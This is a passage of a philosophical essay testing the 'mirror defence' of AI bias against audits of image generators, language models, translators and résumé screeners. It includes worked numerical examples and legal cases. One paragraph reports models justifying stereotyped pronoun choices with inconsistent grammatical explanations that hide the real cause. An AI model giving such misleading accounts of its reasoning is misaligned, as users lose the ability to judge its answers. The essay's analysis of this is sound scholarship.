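The evidence that models amplify bias is stronger when their outputs are compared with the real world than when they are compared with the training corpus. It is strongest for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose invented workers were usually more segregated by gender than real workers, and for image generators' pictures of jobs that men dominate. The two image audits don't support the same claim about jobs that women dominate, and Gemini's slope and Nova Canvas's pictures are also exceptions. None of the models in these studies came out in 2026, so critics would need to measure the newest systems before claiming that they exaggerate society.

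Overcorrected outputs also fail to match society. Gemini's outputs overstate women's share of software developers by 65 percentage points, so they don't mirror the profession. But critics can't count such cases as amplification, and the cause may be different too. If a company reduced the tuning that produced the female engineers, its model might exaggerate men's majority instead.

When a study records only two genders, a model whose outputs are less varied than reality must either exaggerate the real majority or reverse it. With ages, names or life stories, a model can lose variety without favouring any group. For example, if every lamp maker it invents is 41, and the real average age is 41, the average is correct but the real range of ages is missing.

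## Does exaggeration defeat the mirror defence?

The philosopher Silk (2024) writes that if an algorithm doesn't produce a picture of a female CEO, that is not the algorithm's fault, because "it simply reflects what it sees". This is the whole mirror defence, and it combines three claims: the women are missing because of what the algorithm sees, the output is faithful to what it sees, and the algorithm is not to blame. Evidence that a model exaggerates affects each claim differently.

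Exaggeration makes the mirror description false. If women are 40% of lampwrights and 28% of those in a model's corpus, but only 6% of those it draws, the model reflects neither the trade nor the corpus. However, the evidence covers only the model, kind of request and baseline measured. Finding that GPT-4 exaggerates when it invents workers doesn't show that an image generator does too, or that GPT-4 exaggerates for every kind of request.

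Much of the mirror explanation survives the finding that models exaggerate bias. Deery and a co-author, both philosophers, say that if the data are biased, so are the algorithms. Amplification is no evidence against that, because a model needs an initial skew to amplify, and this usually comes from the data. Critics can still reject the word "only" in the claim that the model only reflects its data.

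It is harder to say how much of an error comes from the data. In the lampwright example, women's share falls by 12 points between society and the corpus and by another 22 between the corpus and the output, but fixing the data could remove more than 12 of those 34 points. Suppose the model works like a low temperature setting, which raises the odds to a power. A power of about 2.9 turns the corpus's 28% into the output's 6%. With an accurate corpus, the same model would draw only 23% women. Fixing the data alone would therefore remove 17 points of the error, and fixing the model alone would remove 22. These add up to more than 34 because each cause increases the effect of the other.

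Exaggeration also weakens the excuse that nobody at the company is to blame. In the Nonprofit Quarterly interview *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares a learning algorithm to the coating on a mirror, which affects how much the glass magnifies or distorts. She says no algorithm is neutral, because developers can change it to alter what it magnifies. A developer can't blame society for the part of a skew that the model added. The developer may still not be at fault, however, if it didn't know about the exaggeration or had no easy way to avoid it.

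Defending an output as accurate fails if the output exaggerates the bias in society. But someone might defend the same output on other grounds, for example that a company shouldn't decide what lampwrights look like. That person rejects the first premise of the amplification argument, so critics would need a different reply.

Some justifications for leaving bias uncorrected depend on the output describing society accurately, even though they seem not to. Silk worries that correcting for bias can distort our understanding of society. *Silver Lining or Just a Glimmer?* (2024), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, raises the same worry and adds that correction might hide inequalities that people need to see. These are good reasons not to draw women as half of all lampwrights without saying so, but they don't justify keeping the figure at 6%, because moving it to 40% would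 give users a better understanding of the trade.

### The critic's dilemma

A defender who loses the argument on one baseline can move to another. Critics can reply with a dilemma:

- If a model exaggerates its corpus, it does not mirror the corpus.
- If it matches a corpus that itself under-represents women, it does not mirror society.

The dilemma depends on a distinction made by Seshadri and colleagues. They say that comparing a model with its training data answers a fundamentally different question from comparing it with real-world statistics, because the second comparison tests the data and the model together. They don't use this distinction to argue against the mirror defence, so the dilemma goes beyond what they claim.

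Predictive policing, one of Silk's own examples, illustrates the second half of the dilemma. The software often learns from crime data from biased policing. Software that matched those data perfectly would reflect where the police had looked for crime, which may differ from where people commit it. Silk concludes that we have a duty to correct the policing as well as the data. That seems right, but the example also shows why "it simply reflects what it sees" is a poor defence of the software's predictions.

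Some models escape the dilemma. The table shows several combinations for the lampwrights.

| Women in the trade | Women in the corpus | Women in the output | What the output matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 6% | Neither |
| 40% | 28% | 28% | The corpus |
| 40% | 28% | 40% | The trade |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Both |

If the true share of women is 40%, a model that draws 40% women matches society, whether or not its corpus did. The mirror comparison fits well when the corpus was also accurate. But if the corpus showed 28%, something in training raised the share, perhaps on purpose. The defender can then say that the output is accurate, but not that copying the data made it so. Google's Imagen 4 Fast comes close to matching the American workforce, at least on average.

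A defender who claimed only that outputs match the corpus can also ignore the second half of the dilemma. Google's 2016 statement about "content from across the web" was a claim of this kind. Stable Diffusion nearly matches its corpus when prompted with its own training captions, since amplification then averages less than one point. But matching the corpus is a much weaker excuse than matching society. A teacher who wants pictures for a careers leaflet has little reason to care whether they resemble 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web.

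### Getting the order right

Defenders can reply that a mirror doesn't have to be perfect. Even models that exaggerate usually put occupations in roughly the right order, from most male to most female. They also order salaries fairly well. Van der Linden and colleagues compared the order of salaries in their models' profiles with the order in official statistics and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order.

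A defender could reply that a model that exaggerates bias is still a mirror in Shannon Vallor's sense of the word. A review of her book, *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, quotes her as saying that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort" what they show. But anyone who uses the word this way can no longer infer from it that the outputs are accurate, and the mirror defence depends on that inference.

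Whether an approximate match is good enough depends on what people use the output for. Kotek and colleagues similarly say that the right way to represent social groups depends partly on a model's purpose. A model that draws 6% of lampwrights as women gives the right answer to someone asking whether lampwrights or nurses include more women, but it misleads a woman who wants to know whether she would be the only woman in a workshop. If ten lampwrights are picked at random from the real trade, which is 40% women, the chance that all of them are men is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At the model's rate, it is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

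The salary figures have the same limitation. They can help readers find out which jobs pay well, if one ignores the models' inflated pay for chief executives, but not study the pay gap between men and women, which the models mostly left out.

A mirror can also provide evidence of injustice. *AI & relationships*, a set of notes on Vallor's book, quotes her as saying that AI makes the scale of racism, sexism and other biases "impossible to deny". She is talking about the data, where the point is fairly safe. Using a model's outputs as the evidence would be riskier. If someone used Stable Diffusion's nearly all-male images of judges to criticise the American judiciary, others could reply that the real one has far more women. Official statistics make a better case, and people would need them anyway to check whether the images are accurate.

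So a defender who claims an approximate match should say how large an error is acceptable and for what use, preferably before seeing the results. And if a skew is excusable because it is accurate, only the accurate part is excusable. Women's share of the lampwright trade is 10 points from an even split and their share of the pictures is 44 points from one, so accuracy would excuse only 10 of those 44 points.

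### People exaggerate too

A defender might instead say that the model mirrors what people believe. If people's stereotypes exaggerate real differences, we should expect a model that accurately mirrors those stereotypes to amplify the differences relative to labour statistics.

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain why beliefs might be exaggerated in this way. They start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky: when people think about a group, the types of member that come to mind most easily are the ones that set it apart. Bordalo and colleagues measure how *representative* a type t is of a group G by comparing G with a reference group, −G:

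> representativeness = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

One example is the stereotype that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Floridians are elderly, and more are between 19 and 44 than in any other age bracket. But the ratio of Florida's share to the national share is highest for the elderly, so they come to mind first and people overestimate how many there are.

In one version of the model, the share of a group that people believe to be of type t is proportional to

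> Pr(t | G) × [Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)]^θ

The number θ sets how much representativeness distorts the belief, and at θ = 0 the belief is accurate. Suppose women are 40% of lampwrights and half of all workers. With θ = 1, women get a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and men get 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so people believe that about 31% of lampwrights are women. With θ = 0.75, the figure is 33%, the same as in the invented survey. Matching the model's 6% would require a θ of nearly 6.

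Bordalo and colleagues also prove a more general result about quantities such as income. If the ratio of one group's frequencies to the other's rises steadily along the scale, people will overestimate the average of the higher group and underestimate that of the lower one. Psychologists say that such a stereotype has a *kernel of truth*, because the higher group really is higher, though by less than people think. Stereotypes can be much less accurate when two groups are very similar. If the types have the same order of frequency in both groups, the type that comes to mind first for at least one group is not its most common one, as with Florida's elderly.

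All this makes the reply plausible, but a model can exaggerate in ways that people wouldn't. We can use Bordalo and colleagues' formula to compare human beliefs with a model's outputs at different sampling settings, though they don't do so themselves. The table shows the share of lampwrights that a person with θ = 1 would believe are women, and the share who would be women in the outputs of a model that has learned the true share and samples at a temperature of 0.5.

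| People compare lampwrights with | Share they believe to be women | Share in the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, 50% women | 31% | 31% |
| Other metalworkers, 20% women | 64% | 31% |

People exaggerate whatever is distinctive about a group, while a low temperature exaggerates whatever is common. Both exaggerate the same trait if the comparison group is evenly split. But compared with other metalworkers, lampwrights are unusual for their share of women, so people would overestimate the number of women while the model would still exaggerate the share of men. An experiment by Bordalo and colleagues supports this part of their theory. They showed participants a group of everyday objects beside a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates for the first group shifted toward the types that had become distinctive.

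It's also unclear whether people exaggerate enough. Bordalo and colleagues' review of earlier research reports stronger evidence of exaggeration in stereotypes about age and politics than in those about race and gender. Many studies of race and gender found roughly accurate beliefs, and others found that people underestimated or overestimated the real differences. This is a problem for the reply because most of the evidence of amplification by AI models concerns gender.

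Politics is therefore a good place to give the reply its best chance. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied Bordalo and colleagues' theory to six language models. They took ten questions from a large American election survey, such as whether the government or private insurance should pay for health care. Republicans and Democrats had given their own positions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7, and respondents had also said where they thought each party stood. The researchers asked the models to place the parties too, and measured exaggeration with the formula

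> believed Republican average = true average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

A γ of zero means no exaggeration. The human respondents averaged 0.44, and the models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would estimate the Republican average at about 4.9, and GPT-3.5 would estimate it at about 6.2.

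The spread around these averages is wide, so the small difference between Llama 3 8B and people means little. Party supporters also answered a different question from the one put to people and models. Supporters described their own views, while people and models placed *the party*, whose official position may be more extreme than its supporters' views. That could make people and models seem to exaggerate more than they do, but it doesn't explain why the models went further than people, because both answered the same question.

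A defender would also have to say whose beliefs the model mirrors. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) compared five models' outputs about occupations with men's and women's perceptions of them. GPT-4o came closest to human perceptions overall, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini were furthest from them. Nearly all the models were slightly closer to men's perceptions than to women's.

Even if the output matched people's beliefs perfectly, the defence would differ from the one that Silk and Prisma offered, because the output would be an accurate record of a mistake. That record is useful to someone who asks what people assume about lampwrights, but most users ask about lampwrights themselves. In the pronoun tests by Kotek and colleagues, the models seldom mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous, and when the researchers pressed them, they often cited grammar. For a sentence in which a teaching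 assistant reminds a professor of something, one explanation was that "he" meant the professor because that was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", the explanation was that the teaching assistant was the closest noun. A user would have no way of knowing that the answer probably reflected a stereotype.

### Repairing the model

Another reply is that exaggeration is a technical fault, and that once developers fix it, the outputs will match society and the mirror defence will be true again.

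If a developer corrected a model so that its outputs matched the workforce, the model would not be exaggerating it, and critics who rely on measurements would have to accept the new ones. But the correction would not justify the outputs people received before it. To make a model match society, someone has to choose a country, a year and a set of job categories, measure the outputs against them, and adjust the model until they agree. The developer could then claim that the outputs are accurate, but not that they came out that way without anyone choosing it.

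It also isn't clear how easy the repair would be. Kotek and colleagues argue that corrections after training are difficult and certainly imperfect, because they steer a model away from what its designers built it to do. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions instead, to resemble the requests people actually make.

Jeoung and colleagues tried the easiest fix, changing the prompt. They scored how heavily a model's answers leaned on the most distinctive position of a party's supporters. On the political questions, GPT-4's score fell from about 115 to 27 when the prompt began with a warning about this kind of exaggeration. The survey respondents' own answers scored about 18. But the same warning made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5's score, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 11 to 17.

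Those last two models scored lower than the real respondents before any repair, even though both exaggerated by the γ measure. A developer who relied on one score could therefore believe a model was accurate when another test would show it wasn't.

### When the outputs overshoot

The amplification argument also applies when models over-represent women, which critics may like better. If a model that makes 6% of the lampwrights it draws women fails as a mirror, so does a model that makes about 94% of them women in its stories. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories that language models wrote about people in 106 occupations. Women were the characters in more than 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men passed 80% for only five. Men's median share across occupations was below 20% for every model.

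Critics should accept that this argument applies whichever way an output errs. No one can justify an output by saying it matches society when it doesn't. A company that wants half the lampwrights in its AI's outputs to be women can't claim that the result reflects the trade. It can say openly that it is aiming for equal representation, accept that the outputs will intentionally differ from the workforce, and defend that aim on its merits. It then has to answer the complaint, which the Blog of the APA also raises, that views about how the world should be are subjective.

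Critics who object to inaccuracy only when it favours men need a reason other than the inaccuracy itself. Van der Linden and colleagues offer one, arguing that a departure from labour statistics isn't enough to show harm. In their view, showing nearly all housekeepers as Hispanic clearly reinforces a harmful stereotype, while showing too many women in high-status professions could count as aspirational.

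That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about harm that the measurements can't establish. It also has limits, as in an example that Van der Linden and colleagues themselves mention: in 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. When a user asks for a historical scene, some of the facts are already fixed, and nothing about those pictures was aspirational.

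### Would an exact mirror be acceptable?

Some critics of biased AI may dislike the amplification argument for a different reason. It appears to imply that a model may reproduce an unequal society as long as it does so accurately. If the complaint about Stable Diffusion is that only 3% of the judges it drew were women, when the real figure is 34%, then the complaint seems to disappear once the model draws 34%.

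Critics can point out exaggeration without conceding that an output would be acceptable if it matched society. Their argument is an *internal critique*, which tests a position by a standard that its supporters accept. Suppose a landlord says that a rent is fair because the neighbours pay the same, and the tenant finds out that the neighbours pay much less. The tenant has answered the landlord without agreeing that the neighbours' rent is fair. Similarly, if a defender claims that matching society makes an output acceptable, critics can answer by showing that the output doesn't match.

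For the same reason, the argument proves less than some critics might want. The tenant has shown only that the landlord's reason for calling the rent fair was bad, not that the rent is unfair. Likewise, evidence of exaggeration removes one justification for an output but doesn't settle whether the output is wrong.

Researchers who measure amplification often decline to endorse exact mirroring. Seshadri and colleagues note that even a model that preserved the bias in its data exactly "may be undesirable". Van der Linden and colleagues warn that outputs matching labour statistics can "naturalize inequities", or make unequal patterns look normal. If critics argue only against exaggeration, their argument will no longer apply once a developer fixes it, so those who object to exact mirroring should also explain why.

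The reason has to be a further premise. One version, combining points from several of these works, is that a developer shouldn't reproduce an unjust pattern if doing so helps to keep it going or hurts people in some other way. Kotek and colleagues support both parts. They trace women's small share of certain professions to barriers that kept them out. In addition to their point about discrimination, they warn that stereotypes can cause psychological harm. Deery and his co-author likewise say that relying on biased models can further marginalize vulnerable groups, and point to hiring as a well-known concern.

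Kotek and colleagues go further and say that anyone who thinks outputs need no change must believe the product's purpose is to reflect and amplify biased beliefs. This claim is too strong when applied to someone who defends exact mirroring, because they could say the purpose is to give accurate information. The dispute would then be about whether accuracy justifies the harm.

Some evidence suggests that biased outputs influence people. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote essays recommending an occupation for the subject of a biography. Among participants exposed to a biased language model, 71.4% of essays recommended an occupation that fitted the stereotype for the subject's gender, compared with 45.0% in the control condition and 39.0% with a neutral model. The participants wrote the final text themselves, so the difference isn't just the model's wording.

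The result for the neutral model is less encouraging than it looks, because participants with that model recommended stereotypically male occupations for about 60% of both the men and the women. This lowered the score, since a male occupation counts as unstereotypical for a woman, but the advice still favoured male occupations.

The experiment supports the claim that a biased model can change what people recommend. It doesn't show that a model that mirrored the workforce exactly would do so, because no condition tested one. Even if such a model did influence people, that wouldn't be enough to show that it keeps an existing pattern going. If women's share of a trade would have stayed at 40% anyway, a model that shows 40% may not have held anyone back. Critics who say the model sustains the pattern need evidence that the share would have risen without it, or would rise if it showed something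 else.

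## Can the defender say the model is only making its best guess?

A defender can accept all the measurements and still object to how critics use them. Critics add up hundreds of answers and compare the total with society, but a model answers one request at a time. If 70% of the people in a trade are men and a request leaves gender open, "man" is the answer most likely to be right, and the same is true each time someone asks. The answers then add up to 100% men, but the defender claims only that each one is the best guess.

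A defender who gives this reply rejects the second premise of the amplification argument, that an output matches a baseline only if its skew is about as large as the baseline's. The defender holds that a model describes society well if each of its answers is as likely as possible to be true.

### Right more often, but never about women

Imagine a program that has to guess the gender of people in this trade, one by one, with no other clues. If it says "man" for a share f of them, the share of its guesses that are right is

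> 0.7 × f + 0.3 × (1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.4 × f

This number keeps rising until f reaches 100%, so a program that wants to be right as often as possible should always say "man".

| How the program answers | Answers "man" | Right overall | Right about men | Right about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| At random, in proportion | 70% | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

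Matching the trade's 70/30 split lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. For a majority share p, the drop is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never more than 12.5 points. It is zero only when the trade is evenly split or everyone in it has the same gender.

Accuracy on each case therefore conflicts with matching the distribution, and the word "descriptive" doesn't settle which one a developer should aim for. Two developers could both say their model describes the trade as it is, even if one model drew no women and the other drew 30%. The defender is right that critics can't just assume "descriptive" means matching the distribution.

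But the defender has to give up what people usually mean when they say a model mirrors society, which is that its pictures or stories show what society looks like. A set of answers with no women in it doesn't show that. The defender can still say that the model is a good guesser, but its mistakes all fall on the same people, since the program that is right 70% of the time is wrong about every woman.

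A guess also has to be about some fact, and there is no correct gender for the lampwright when a user simply asks for a picture of one. The best-guess defense works better when the fact exists but is missing from the model's input, as is often the case in translation.

### Translating a pronoun

The Hungarian pronoun "ő", the Finnish "hän" and the Turkish "o" can all mean either "he" or "she". A program that translates a news story about an engineer from one of these languages into English usually has to choose one, and the engineer in the story has a gender even if the sentence doesn't indicate it.

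Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested how Google Translate made this choice in April 2018. They put 1,019 occupations from American labour statistics into simple sentences in 12 languages and translated the sentences into English. They also addressed the mirror defence, calling it a "sensible objection" that the pronouns might merely reflect male-dominated fields. If so, they said, the case for changing the software would be weaker.

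On average, 11.76% of the translations used a female pronoun, while women made up 35.94% of workers in the same occupations. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many translations used a neutral pronoun or none that the researchers could identify. Among translations that used a male or female pronoun, about 17% used the female one, still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

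A translator that always made the best guess would also use "she" too rarely, because women are a minority in most of these occupations. The fields where women are the majority are a better test, because the best guess there would usually be "she".

| Field | Women in the US workforce | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical jobs | 75.0% | 22.7% | 51.7% |
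| Education, training and library jobs | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% |

Google Translate chose male pronouns more than twice as often as female ones in all three fields. Some of the individual jobs in each field are mostly male, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The share of translations with female pronouns also varied widely by original language, from about 34% for Finnish and Hungarian to under 3% for Turkish and almost none for Japanese. If the software had been estimating how likely an engineer is to be a woman, its estimate shouldn't have changed that much with the original language.

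Other companies' software had the same problem. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) tested four systems on translations from Turkish to English. The share of female pronouns ranged from 1.11% for Google to 5.07% for Systran, although women were 31.78% of the workforce in Turkey and 47% in the United States. Even in groups of occupations with at least as many women as men, the systems only occasionally chose a female pronoun, though they did so consistently for a few stereotypical jobs, such as nurse and beautician.

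These systems may have based their guesses on stereotypes rather than on who actually holds each job. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian with employment statistics and with a Hungarian survey on which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey than to the statistics. The paper found errors against both genders, but much more often against women.

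In December 2018, Google changed the software to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some requests. Google said in a statement, which Prates and colleagues reproduce, that Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". Google explained where the skew came from, as Prisma and Stability AI did, but it didn't use the explanation to justify leaving the output alone. If Google meant the biases of the workforce, "replicated" was also too mild, because the software had exaggerated them.

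### Nurses, secretaries and the masculine form

More recent systems still use one gender very consistently for most occupations. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) had six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translate 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek, where most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. The texts covered 436 occupations and didn't reveal anyone's gender. On average, a system used the same gender in more than 80% of its translations for 374 of the occupations, and in every translation for 293. Only about 30 occupations were close to balanced.

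The researchers compared these results with an even split and with labour statistics for France and Greece. They score each gender by the relative difference

> (share in the translations − share in the baseline) ÷ share in the baseline

The comparison with labour statistics is called "predictive accuracy", but it measures how closely the mix of masculine and feminine forms matches the mix of men and women in a trade. In a trade that is 70% men, with no other clue to gender, a translator that always used the masculine form would be right as often as possible, yet its score for the feminine form would be (0 − 0.3) ÷ 0.3 = −1, the lowest possible. A translator that chose at random in proportion to the trade's mix would get a perfect score of zero and be wrong 42% of the time. A defender could therefore fairly object that a bad score doesn't show that a system guesses badly.

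However, most of the systems used the masculine form for more than 80% of the French translations about secretaries, although more than 90% of people in that occupation in France were women in 2023. If the texts had been about real secretaries drawn from that workforce, these translations would have been right at most about 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Always using the feminine form would have been right more than 90% of the time, so the defender can't justify those translations as best guesses.

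A defender might answer that the masculine form is a convention rather than a guess. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that people also commonly use masculine forms when they don't know someone's gender. A translator who follows this convention isn't claiming that the secretary is a man. This is a reasonable defence of some of the translations, but it gives up the claim that the model is guessing. It also fails to explain why the systems used mostly feminine forms for nurses and midwives, since the convention would make those masculine too.

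These results come with two cautions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the translators, and it also wrote the English texts and identified the genders in the translations, although its labels were about 98–99% accurate in a separate check. The model also dates from 2024, and newer models may translate differently.

### Offering both forms, or asking

Accuracy and distributional match conflict only because the program has to give a single answer. If it shows both forms, a user who knows the engineer's gender can pick the right one, so every translation can be correct without the program guessing. A chatbot can get the same result by asking whether the engineer is a man or a woman. In English, it can often avoid the question by writing "they". Prates and colleagues argue that translators should keep a text neutral where the language allows it.

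Staliunaite, Cheng and Vlachos argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that a translation system should be confident when only one translation is correct and uncertain when the source is ambiguous. A system that met this standard could use its uncertainty to decide when to show a second form or ask the user. A system that was nearly certain every nurse is a woman would fail to do either, even if it could display both forms.

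Showing both forms becomes impractical when a text mentions many people. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about six people in a bar, each identified only by their job. Google Translate made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber masculine in Greek, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine. With two options for each person, the sentence has 2⁶, or 64, possible translations. A program could let users change each person separately, but few would bother in a long report.

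There may also be nobody who can answer. Someone reading a foreign news story usually doesn't know the engineer's gender either, and software that translates thousands of product listings overnight has no user to ask. A neutral wording is then the best option if the language has one. In the French and Greek tests, the systems kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases on average. When none of this works, the developer has to decide whether it matters more to be right as often as possible or to avoid being wrong about the same people every time.

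### A small difference and a short list

If an employer has 1,000 applicants and time to interview 50, a program that screens them has to leave out 950. Choosing only the highest scorers can turn a small difference between groups into a much larger one. The best-guess reply is still attractive here, because the employer does want to know who will probably do the job well.

If two equally large groups of applicants have scores that follow the usual bell curve, and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the difference between the groups is small. An applicant picked at random from the higher-scoring group outscores one picked at random from the other group only about 56% of the time.

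| Applicants who pass the cut-off | Share from the higher-scoring group |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 54% |
| Top 20% | 57% |
| Top 5% | 60% |
| Top 1% | 63% |

With a cut-off at the top 5%, about 6.0% of one group and 4.0% of the other get an interview, so the first group is about 1.5 times as likely to get one. This ratio grows as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top, where even a small shift makes a large proportional change in the share of a group above the cut-off.

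An uneven short list doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. If the scores measure ability correctly, the people on the list are the best 5%, and the uneven split follows from that. But if the groups are equally able and the model has wrongly marked one of them down by 0.2 standard deviations, the list looks the same. An employer who sees only the list can't tell an accurate ranking from one with a small error whose effect the cut-off has enlarged.

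A program that aims for the best guess may also have a reason to treat identical applications differently. Résumés are imperfect evidence of ability, so the most accurate estimate combines what the résumé shows with what is typical of similar people:

> estimated ability = group average + r × (résumé score − group average)

The number r is the share of the variation in résumé scores that reflects real ability. Suppose r is one half and the group averages are 0.1 and −0.1. Two applicants with the same résumé score of 1 then get estimates of 0.55 and 0.45, and the first gets the interview because of their group. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*.

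If the averages are correct, these estimates are the most accurate possible from the résumé and the group. But using the group improves them very little. In this example, group membership accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores, and the employer would probably learn far more from an interview or a work test.

### The same résumé under two names

Researchers can test whether a model treats applicants differently by sending it the same résumé under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and 6,007 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. They paired applicants who had identical education and work histories, but gave one a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model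 judged 24,024 of these pairs, and 13 also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the models gave their best guesses. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share of "yes" answers for five of the models.

| Model | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
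| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured White names or men. The 13 newer models favoured Black names or showed no clear difference, and ten of the 12 newer ones tested on gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini's race and gender gaps were both small enough to be due to chance.

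Human recruiters in the United States tend to favour White names, while most of these models favour Black names. Gao and colleagues modelled their test on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was somewhat larger, so it may have exaggerated the recruiters' bias. The comparison is rough because the size of the gap also depends on how often the recruiters and the model respond positively overall. The newer models that clearly favour Black names don't mirror the recruiters' bias at all.

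The best-guess reply doesn't fit these results either. The applicants and advertisements were the same for every model, so nothing about the applicants can explain why GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names while GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. At most one of the two models can have been making the best guess about who would do the job well.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That would fit the shift toward women in the tuned OLMo models, but they didn't test this explanation. The claim that models changed direction between generations also depends on a single model from before 2024. All the models received the same short instruction, and a different one might have changed the results.

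Commercial models also favoured women in another résumé-ranking test, JobFair. Gadhia and colleagues report that the preference was consistent in several industries, and they take it as a sign that post-training can overcompensate.

Other audits reached different results even for the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé tests of one version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

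The form of the question may account for some of the disagreement. A study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses, had models rank invented applicants for a range of jobs instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. A yes-or-no test detects a preference only when it changes the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both applicants in 94% of the pairs that differed by race, so the test would have missed any slight preference in those pairs. If the model had been forced to put one applicant first, the same preference could have decided many more of the pairs. An employer who uses a model to pick a few people from a large pool therefore can't rely on a small gap in a yes-or-no test.

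### A true average and one applicant

Suppose a model used a correct group average, and only to improve its guesses. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar case in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which women challenged a pension plan that required them to pay more than men. According to the Court's opinion, which Leagle reproduces, the department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. It had worked out from mortality tables and its own experience that the women would live a few years longer on average, which made their pensions more expensive.

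In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, the Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men but still ruled against the department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits an employer from discriminating against "any individual" because of that individual's sex. According to LSD.Law's summary of the case, the law forbids treating people as mere components of a class even when the generalization about the class is true.

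The average was true of women as a group, but many women die earlier than the average man. A woman who died soon after she retired would have paid extra throughout her career for years she never lived. Nobody knew in advance which women would die early, so the department could reply that its forecast was the best one available. But the forecast would still be wrong about her, and she could do nothing to change the average that determined her payments.

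If men and women pay the same and receive the same monthly pension, men on average pay for part of the women's longer retirements, which someone could think unfair. The ruling puts the individual's claim to equal treatment ahead of that cost to men.

Title VII applies to hiring as well as to pensions, and the argument is in one way stronger for hiring. The department had no practical way to find out how long each employee would live, but an employer can learn more about an applicant by asking for a work sample or holding an interview. A screening program that gave two applicants with identical résumés 0.55 and 0.45 because of the averages for their sexes would be doing much the same thing as the department. The same would be true if the program favoured women. Gao and colleagues also object to a preference in either direction, because it fails to treat applicants equally.

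The ruling applies less broadly when a program never uses anyone's sex or race. An employer may prefer applicants with better test results, even if one group does better on average, because it is judging each applicant on their own results. A program could also rely on a clue that is more common in one group, such as a gap in employment. The department had openly sorted its employees by sex, so *Manhart* doesn't settle what happens when a rule looks neutral but affects one group more. American law calls this *disparate impact*, and an employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it.

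Courts are now considering this question for AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its screening software rejected him at least 80 times. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that the judge, Rita Lin, earlier dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let others go ahead. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters out applicants through indirect signs such as employment gaps, which can affect people with illnesses or disabilities. Workday denies the allegations and says its software looks only at qualifications and its customers make the hiring decisions. As a lawyer says in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminates.

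*Manhart* also does not directly apply to a translation or a picture, because nobody loses a job or pays more for a pension as a result. A wrong pronoun in a news story is often a small mistake that someone can correct. But its reasoning about individuals still applies to some extent when the text is about a real person. If a program translates a female surgeon's Turkish biography into an English one about a man, it misdescribes her even though most surgeons are men.

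## What should a specification ask for, if leaving the model alone does not give a mirror?

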